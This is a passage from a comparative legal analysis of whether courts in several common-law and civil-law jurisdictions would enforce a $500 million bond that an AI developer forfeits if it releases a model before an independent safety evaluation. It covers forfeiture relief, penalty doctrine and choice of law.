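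West thinks this was a mistake. Two commercial parties had chosen the condition, and in West's view Sonova had no right that it could forfeit until it met that condition. West cites an argument by the law professors Jody Kraus and Robert Scott that conditions are always material, because each side accepts a price for the risks the conditions allocate. West also points to a Delaware case in which the sellers of a business would earn an extra payment if a government contract was extended for six years. The extension lasted five and a half years, and the judge refused to treat that as close enough.

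The first of these objections would be weaker in the developer's case, because the $500 million in escrow was its own money before it signed. But the condition is hard to call immaterial, since the only thing the charity wanted from the contract was for the developer to wait for the report. A deadline for sending the charity a copy might be easier to excuse. If the developer waited for the report but sent the copy two days late, a judge could well refuse to let it lose $500 million.

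West suggests that parties state in the contract that a condition is a material part of their exchange, but isn't sure a court would treat the statement as conclusive. A safety bond should include this statement for the promise to wait but not for the paperwork, because a judge might give it less weight if the contract attached it to every condition.

#### California's statute

California Civil Code § 3275 makes relief easier to get for careless parties and harder for those who breach deliberately. Someone who loses property or money through a forfeiture may obtain relief by fully compensating the other party, unless they committed a "grossly negligent, willful, or fraudulent breach of duty". Unlike under § 229, relief does not depend on whether the term was material.

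Since the charity has lost almost nothing, full compensation might cost the developer little more than its legal fees. Relief would depend mainly on how the early release happened. A deliberate release could not qualify under § 3275, but the developer could still argue that the $500 million is an unenforceable penalty. In *Freedman v. The Rector* (1951), a buyer who had wilfully backed out of a land purchase still recovered the part of his payment that exceeded the seller's damages. California's highest court reasoned that letting the seller keep the excess would amount to a penalty.

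### Can a developer cure a past release?

A developer can't go back and wait three weeks in the way that a tenant can pay overdue rent or a borrower can repay a debt. If the bond was meant to ensure that nobody used the model before an evaluator had examined it, no court can now achieve that result. On that reading, the developer fails the second Shiloh factor and the judge doesn't consider the others.

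The developer would argue that the charity wanted an independent evaluation of the model and now has one. Cases between landlords and tenants give this argument some support. In *Expert Clothing v Hillgate House* (1985), a tenant missed a deadline for rebuilding work, and the Court of Appeal held that the tenant could still remedy the breach by doing the work late if that would undo the harm to the landlord. Judges have also considered letting tenants keep their leases without fully repairing the damage. In a 1990 case about a lease with nearly 60 years to run, Lord Templeman said that a judge could spare the tenant more than £600,000 of work that would benefit nobody.

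The developer's argument, if a court accepted it, would encourage other developers to release early. Suppose a developer is 99 percent sure that its model will pass, and knows that a court will return its property if it does. It would release early, because it could gain $200 million and would face only a 1 percent chance of losing $500 million, or an expected loss of $5 million. The bond would then secure only a promise not to release a model that later fails, rather than a promise to wait for the report, and the public would have much less protection from developers that are confident and wrong.

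The charity should therefore have the contract state the result the forfeiture secures, for example that no member of the public has access to an unexamined model. Such a statement does not bind a judge, but without it the developer's description of that result will sound more plausible.

The type of release matters too, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall published weights. A contract could allow a short cure period for a hosted model, perhaps 48 hours from the first notice, and none for published weights. A court could still grant relief afterwards, as it did for Vauxhall, which had ignored a 28-day notice, but it would have less sympathy for a developer that had wasted a fair chance to fix its mistake.

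### An accidental release

To apply the factors, suppose the forfeited property is $500 million worth of shares, which an English court clearly has the power to restore. Suppose also that the clause has survived the penalty test, and that the shares pass directly to the charity without first creating a debt.

In the first version, the evaluator sends a draft report, and the developer's release team mistakes it for the final one. Nobody notices the mistake for three weeks. The final report then finds no problem. The developer tells the charity what happened, offers to pay its costs, and adds a second approval step for future releases.

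The developer would have a good case if the judge accepted that the report achieved the purpose of the bond. The breach was not wilful. The evaluator had already done most of its work, which makes the breach less grave than releasing a model that no outsider had examined. The $500 million far exceeds the charity's loss, and keeping the shares would give the charity a windfall from a clerical error.

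The charity's best reply is that the public faced the same risk whatever the developer was thinking, and that a company with so much at stake should have checked. A judge might also hesitate to give relief because the parties were well advised and could have included an exception for mistakes. In *BICC*, Lord Justice Dillon accepted that a court can give relief under a commercial agreement, but called the commercial setting highly relevant to whether it should.

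An English court would probably still return the shares if it could resolve the problem of cure. It could require the developer to pay the charity's costs and keep the bond in place for its next model. In California, the developer would probably succeed under § 3275 unless the judge found gross negligence, a real risk if the release team had no proper checks. In Delaware, the developer would probably fail under § 229 even though the breach was an accident, because that rule depends on whether waiting was material and does not mention fault.

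### A release to beat a rival

In the second version, a rival announces a launch date. The developer's executives know that the report is three weeks away, but they estimate that releasing first is worth $200 million and decide not to wait for it. The report turns out to be as clean as it was in the first version.

The charity has still lost nothing, so the gap in value is unchanged, and that gap can sometimes outweigh a deliberate breach. In *Freifeld v West Kensington Court* (2015), the Court of Appeal gave relief to tenants who had knowingly sublet without permission, because forfeiture would have given the landlord a valuable lease, out of all proportion to any harm.

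But every other factor now weighs against the developer. It broke the contract wilfully, for profit, in exactly the situation the bond was meant to cover. It did not know the report would be clean, so the lack of harm was partly luck. If a judge returned the shares on condition that the developer pay for the charity's trivial loss, the developer would have bought its way out of the promise for almost nothing, which Lord Wilberforce said equity would not allow.

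An English court would therefore probably refuse relief. Because relief is discretionary and judges can set terms, the court might conceivably return the shares on condition that the developer give up its $200 million profit. But those terms normally cover the other party's loss rather than the wrongdoer's gain. A deliberate breach would also rule out relief under California's § 3275. A Delaware court would reach the same result as for the accident, because waiting for the report was equally material whether the developer chose not to wait or forgot.

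## Choosing the governing law

The parties can choose which country's law governs the bond. Under the promise draft, a New York court would almost certainly let the developer keep its $500 million, but the developer could well lose it under English law. Some other countries are stricter about penalties than England, while many outside the common-law world enforce penalties and reduce only excessive ones. But an American judge does not always have to respect the parties' choice, so a drafter also has to plan for where the developer will be sued.

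### Australia and New Zealand

Australian courts recognise legitimate interests beyond the loss a claimant could recover as damages. In *Paciocco v Australia and New Zealand Banking Group Limited* (2016), a bank charged a credit-card customer A$35, and later A$20, for each late payment, although each one cost the bank only about A$3. The bank's expert also counted the costs of provisions for bad debts, the extra capital regulators required, and collection. According to the High Court of Australia's summary, the majority accepted all of these as legitimate interests, even though the bank could not have recovered them as damages, and the bank kept the fees.

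The charity could use *Paciocco* to argue that it can enforce the clause without provable damages. But the bank in that case was protecting its own money, so a charity protecting strangers would be asking the court to extend the principle further. It might do better with the older Australian exception for harm that nobody can value in money. If both arguments failed, an Australian judge would reduce the amount payable instead of voiding the clause, which would not help a charity with no loss.

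New Zealand's leading case, the Supreme Court's *127 Hobson Street Limited v Honey Bees Preschool Limited* (2020), is closer to the running example because the beneficiary's business did well despite the breach. A preschool had rented the fifth floor of an Auckland building with a single lift. The landlord promised to have a second lift working by 31 July 2016. If he missed the date, he and his company would cover the preschool's rent and other lease payments until the end of the initial six-year lease. The lift was about 20 months late, but the preschool had been full since 2015.

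The landlord still had to cover three years and five months of payments. The judges asked whether this was out of all proportion to the preschool's legitimate interests, so that one could fairly call it "exorbitant". They assessed those interests at the time of signing, when the preschool was a new business that had spent about NZ$500,000 fitting out its premises and had good reason to worry about parents queuing for one lift. They also accepted deterrence as a legitimate aim, since deterring breach means securing performance.

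The landlord objected that a single day's delay would have cost him just as much. The judges agreed that this mattered but rejected the objection because he had had two years and seven months to install the lift. A court would reject the same objection from a developer that loses $500 million for releasing a day early, provided the evaluator had a reasonable deadline.

The charity's difficulty in New Zealand is that the Supreme Court there reads *ParkingEye* narrowly. It thought the UK Supreme Court had counted only the parking company's own broader commercial aims, and disagreed with some academics who thought the interests of third parties, such as shoppers, had counted. The charity would therefore have to show that public safety is its own aim, and persuade a judge that the aim need not be commercial. It has a real chance, but probably a slightly worse one than in England.

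A generous test doesn't guarantee quick payment either. The courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial centre that applies English common law, also follow *Cavendish*. In *Sowwah Square Investment* (2026), a shopping-mall owner asked the ADGM Court of First Instance for judgment without a trial against a tenant that had stopped paying rent. The judge awarded the rent but sent the late fees and a double-rent clause to trial, because neither side had produced evidence of what was normal in that market. A charity would do well to have its evidence ready before it sues.

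### Singapore

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered the English test and rejected it in *Denka Advantech Pte Ltd and another v Seraya Energy Pte Ltd* (2020). A chemicals group had agreed to buy electricity until January 2021 but withdrew in 2014, after market prices fell. The contracts required it to pay 40 percent of its expected bills for the remaining years, about S$30.8 million.

The trial judge called this a penalty, partly because the seller could not show how it had arrived at 40 percent. The appeal judges enforced it. The seller's expert estimated that termination would cost the seller between S$19.0 million and S$46.8 million, so the sum was within the range of losses the parties could have expected. A Singapore court may therefore accept a roughly chosen number if an expert can later justify it from facts that existed at signing.

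But the judges held that compensation is the only legitimate interest the penalty rule recognises. They used Lord Dunedin's four tests to ask whether the sum was a genuine pre-estimate of the likely loss. They thought Mr Makdessi's disloyalty had caused a real loss that was hard to measure, so the clauses in *Cavendish* would have been upheld in Singapore too. They described the reasoning in *ParkingEye* as "a step too far", since the parking company had lost nothing when drivers overstayed.

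The charity lost nothing either, so its claim would almost certainly fail in Singapore. The Singapore Court of Appeal treated a penal clause as void, so the charity would have to prove ordinary damages. The four rival developers that bind one another would have a much better case, because each expects to lose customers to a company that releases early.

### Canada

Canadian courts had not adopted the *Cavendish* test by 2019, according to Bennett Jones' *Supreme Court May Consider Enforceability of Liquidated Damages*. Ontario courts have instead decided some disputes outside the penalty rule, by treating the clause as a forfeiture and asking whether enforcing it would be unconscionable.

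The most recent appellate example is the Court of Appeal for Ontario's *International Capital Management Inc. v. Optimize Inc* (2025). Two brothers sold their wealth-management clients to another firm, which paid them C$747,094.34 in fees. They had to refund all of it if more than 15 percent of the transferred assets moved to a business connected with them, and about 32 percent did. The brothers argued that the refund was a penalty, but the judges called it a forfeiture because the buyer had paid the fees before anyone knew whether the assets would stay. The brothers could not show unequal bargaining power or unfair terms, so they had to repay the full amount.

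The judges also repeated earlier advice that courts should avoid treating a clause as a penalty if they can treat it as a forfeiture. This suggests that an Ontario drafter should put the $500 million in escrow at signing. The developer would then have parted with the money before anyone knew whether it would wait, and a large company with good lawyers would struggle to argue that the deal was unconscionable. Under the promise draft, where no money is paid in, the developer could argue much more easily for the ordinary penalty rule, and the charity would probably lose.

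The analogy is far from perfect, because the brothers were giving back the buyer's money, whereas the developer would lose its own. Ontario courts can also order the return of a deposit if keeping it would be "penal or unconscionable", a test quoted in Bennett Jones' *When A Deposit Becomes A Penalty*. The brothers asked the Supreme Court of Canada to settle how the penalty and forfeiture rules relate, but the court's docket for *International Capital Management Inc., et al. v. Optimize Inc* (2026) shows that it refused in May 2026 to hear the appeal. Ontario may be the best common-law choice for an escrow, but the argument for it depends on a short judgment about quite different facts.

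The price draft also looks safe in Ontario. In a 2024 case on a loan commitment fee, the appeal court rejected a ruling that the unpaid C$326,500 was a penalty. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains that neither the borrower nor the lender had defaulted.

### Countries that enforce penalties but reduce them

Unlike common-law countries, most civil-law countries, whose private law rests on a code, treat penalty clauses as valid. The beneficiary doesn't have to prove a loss, but a judge can reduce an excessive sum. The charity would therefore expect to collect something, though perhaps much less than $500 million. French and German law also have no doctrine of consideration, so the charity would not need to pay for the evaluation to make the promise binding.

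#### France

Article 1231-5 of the French Civil Code allows a judge to reduce a "manifestly excessive" penalty even if neither party asks, and the parties can't contract out of this power. France's highest civil court confirmed in 2006 that a penalty is due on breach whether or not the creditor has suffered a loss. But French judges measure excess mainly by comparing the penalty with the actual loss. The clean report would therefore hurt the charity's case in France but would hardly matter in England.

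A judge can't award less than the actual loss, but that doesn't protect a charity that lost nothing. A judge who reduces a penalty must explain why it is manifestly excessive, but needs no special reasons to enforce it in full. The award could be anything from a token sum to the full $500 million, and a substantial reduction seems likely. Article 1231-5 also requires a formal demand to perform before the penalty falls due, unless the breach is already final, so the contract should say that an early release is a final breach.

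#### Germany

German law comes closest to enforcing the bond as written. Under § 343 of the Civil Code, a debtor can ask a court to reduce a disproportionately high penalty that it has not yet paid. The judge must consider every legitimate interest of the creditor, including non-financial ones, which suits a safety charity. Section 343 also covers a sum promised for doing something the contract doesn't forbid, so the debtor could still ask for a reduction if the bond were drafted to make the payment a price.

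Section 348 of the Commercial Code takes the protection of § 343 away from merchants who promise a penalty in the course of their business. A commercial company normally counts as a merchant, so an AI developer could not use § 343.

It would still have two other defences. One is the general duty of good faith in § 242 of the Civil Code. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a company that had promised to pay a fixed penalty for every infringing children's heat cushion it sold. The company sold about 7,000, so the penalties came to more than €53 million. Although § 348 applied, the court cut the total to €200,000 because the full sum was extraordinarily out of proportion to the breach.

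The German court reduced the penalty only to the highest sum consistent with good faith, which was more than the amount appropriate under § 343, and suggested twice the appropriate amount as a guide. If a German judge thought $150 million was appropriate for the early release, the charity might keep $300 million. If the judge thought $300 million was appropriate, the full $500 million should stand.

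The other defence is that German courts review standard terms, even in contracts between businesses. If the charity offered every developer the same pre-written bond, a judge could ask whether the penalty put the developer at an unreasonable disadvantage. A clause that fails this test is void, and the court will not reduce the penalty to a lawful amount instead. In a 2003 building case, the Federal Court of Justice refused to allow a standard-form delay penalty above 5 percent of the contract price.

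A bond has no contract price to compare with, so nobody can say what the limit would be. The charity should avoid the test by negotiating the sum separately with each developer and keeping the drafts as evidence. German judges require real negotiation over the particular clause, and a recital that the parties negotiated it is not enough. Alternatively, the developer could propose the terms, since the test protects only the party that did not propose them.

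#### The UNIDROIT Principles

The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts are model contract rules published by an intergovernmental institute. Article 7.4.13 entitles the beneficiary to the agreed sum "irrespective of its actual harm". A judge or arbitrator may reduce the sum to a reasonable amount if it is grossly excessive in light of the harm and "the other circumstances", and the parties can't exclude that power.

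The charity would rely on those other circumstances, such as the $200 million the developer expected to gain. It would probably collect a meaningful amount, but few published decisions indicate how much. The Principles are mainly useful in arbitration. Courts in the EU and the UK treat them as terms of the contract, so the parties still need a national law, and its penalty rule could apply.

### Will an American court respect the choice?

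Suppose the contract chooses English law, but the charity sues the developer at home in California. Courts in California and Delaware both start from § 187 of the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, the American Law Institute's summary of the rules for choosing between legal systems. Because the parties could not validate a penalty merely by saying so in the contract, the stricter part of § 187 applies. A judge will respect the choice of English law unless one of two exceptions applies:

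- England has no substantial relationship to the parties or the deal, and there is no other reasonable basis for choosing its law.
- English law would offend a fundamental policy of another state, such as California. That state must also have a materially greater interest in the issue than England, and its law must be the one that would govern if the parties had chosen none.

The developer would have little success with the first exception if the charity is based in London. A bond between two San Francisco organisations would be more open to this challenge, though they could cite England's well-developed case law as a reasonable basis for their choice.

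The second exception poses the greater risk. The developer would point out that California courts do not let parties waive the penalty rule, which suggests that the rule is a fundamental policy. The charity could answer that, according to the Restatement's commentary, general rules of contract law are rarely fundamental. The commentary gives laws against the oppressive use of bargaining power as an example of rules that can be fundamental, but a rich developer that volunteered for the bond was not oppressed. California's statute also presumes that most commercial clauses fixing damages are valid.

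Whether California's interest is materially greater than England's would then depend heavily on the facts. It may not be if a California company releases a model from California and the charity, the evaluator and the money are all in London. It probably is if only the charity's registered office is in London. If the English connections are strong, a California judge would more likely than not apply English law, but relying on that prediction is risky with $500 million at stake.

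Incorporation in Delaware doesn't remove the problem, because a Delaware judge could decide that California has the greater interest because the developer works there. In *Ascension Insurance Holdings v. Underwood* (2015), the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to apply Delaware law to a California employee's promise not to compete, even though the contract chose Delaware law. The case is not a close match, since California's ban on such promises is an unusually strong policy. But it shows that Delaware judges will override even a choice of their own law.

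The limited partnership suggested earlier as a way to hold the developer's own money would make it harder for the developer to rely on California's penalty rule, because California law generally leaves the internal affairs of a Delaware partnership to Delaware law.

### Will a European court respect it?

Courts in the EU apply the Rome I Regulation, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Article 3 lets the parties choose any country's law, even without a connection to that country. The chosen law also governs the consequences of breach, so a London judge could apply German law to the bond and enforce a penalty under § 348.

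Under Article 3(3), if everything relevant except the choice of law is located in one other country, the parties can't avoid that country's mandatory rules, meaning those they can't waive by contract. Each US state counts as a separate country for this purpose. If a San Francisco developer and a San Francisco charity chose English law for money held in a San Francisco bank, a London judge would still have to apply California's mandatory rules, probably including its penalty rule.

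English judges read this exception narrowly. In 2016 the Court of Appeal refused to apply it to interest-rate contracts between a Portuguese bank and Portuguese transport companies, partly because the parties had used an international standard form. Using a London charity or a London escrow account should be enough to avoid the exception. A judge may also refuse to apply a foreign rule that is manifestly incompatible with local public policy, but this standard is hard to meet.

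### What courts have done with foreign penalties

The decided cases mostly favor enforcement, though they involve more ordinary contracts:

- In 2017 New Zealand's Court of Appeal had to decide whether a lender's late fee of A$500,000 a week was a penalty. The Supreme Court of New Zealand later noted that the law of New South Wales governed the contract, so the appeal judges applied that law. They upheld the fee.
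- In *Pencil Hill v US Città di Palermo* (2016), an Italian football club had missed payments for a player, and the contract roughly doubled what it owed. Arbitrators applying Swiss law reduced the penalty by a quarter. The English High Court enforced their award, because the policy of upholding international awards outweighed the policy against penalties.
- In *Godard v Gray* (1870), a French court had awarded the full sum under a penalty clause in an English shipping contract, unaware that English law would limit the claim to the actual loss. English judges enforced the French judgment anyway.
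- In *Laminoirs v Southwire* (1980), a federal court in Georgia enforced an arbitration award with interest at French rates. It refused to add the further 5 percentage points that French law imposed for late payment, because they were a penalty unrelated to any loss.

*Laminoirs* shows the risk for a charity that has to collect in the United States. But the case concerned an increase imposed by statute, and American courts usually construe the public-policy objection to foreign awards very narrowly. In 1974 a federal appeals court limited the objection to cases where enforcement would violate the forum's "most basic notions of morality and justice". Enforcing payment of a sum that a sophisticated company agreed to pay is unlikely to violate those notions.

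Arbitration in London therefore protects the charity better than a lawsuit in California would. The New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing arbitration awards, requires US courts to enforce a foreign award unless one of a few objections applies, and a mistake about the penalty rule is not one of them. The treaty generally doesn't cover a deal entirely between US citizens with no reasonable connection abroad, which is another reason to choose a foreign charity.

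An English court judgment is a weaker alternative. California's statute on foreign judgments excludes fines and penalties, although courts have traditionally read that exclusion to cover punishment for a public wrong, not a sum owed under a private contract. A judge could also refuse to recognize the judgment if the claim offended California's public policy. The charity avoids most of these problems if the escrow account is in London and the agent must obey an English judgment or award, because it then never has to ask an American court for the money.

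### The choices compared

The results below assume that the charity sues on the promise draft, that the court or tribunal applies the chosen law, and that nobody can prove a financial loss.

| Law | Test | Breach without measurable loss | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Is the sum out of all proportion to a legitimate interest? | The charity may collect everything | The judge finds $500 million extravagant, or rejects the public's safety as the charity's interest |
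| Most US states | Is the sum reasonable given the expected or actual loss? | The charity probably gets nothing | The charity never expected a loss |
| Australia | Is the sum out of all proportion to the interests protected? | The charity may collect everything, especially if nobody can value the harm in money | The judge decides that the harm has a value, and that it is zero |
| New Zealand | Is the consequence exorbitant compared with legitimate interests in performance? | The charity may collect everything | The judge counts only the charity's own, perhaps commercial, aims |
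| Singapore | Is the sum a genuine pre-estimate of loss? | The charity almost certainly gets nothing | Compensation is the only interest that counts |
| Ontario | Unconscionability for a forfeiture, and the stricter penalty rule otherwise | The charity may collect everything from an escrow, but probably nothing on a bare promise | The judge classifies the escrow as a penalty |
| France | Is the sum manifestly excessive? | The charity collects something, probably much reduced | The judge compares the sum with an actual loss of zero |
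| Germany | For merchants, is the sum extraordinarily disproportionate under good faith? | The charity probably collects a large part, perhaps everything | A standard-form bond is void |
| UNIDROIT Principles | Is the sum grossly excessive given the harm and other circumstances? | The charity probably collects a reduced sum | Few decisions show how far a tribunal would reduce it |
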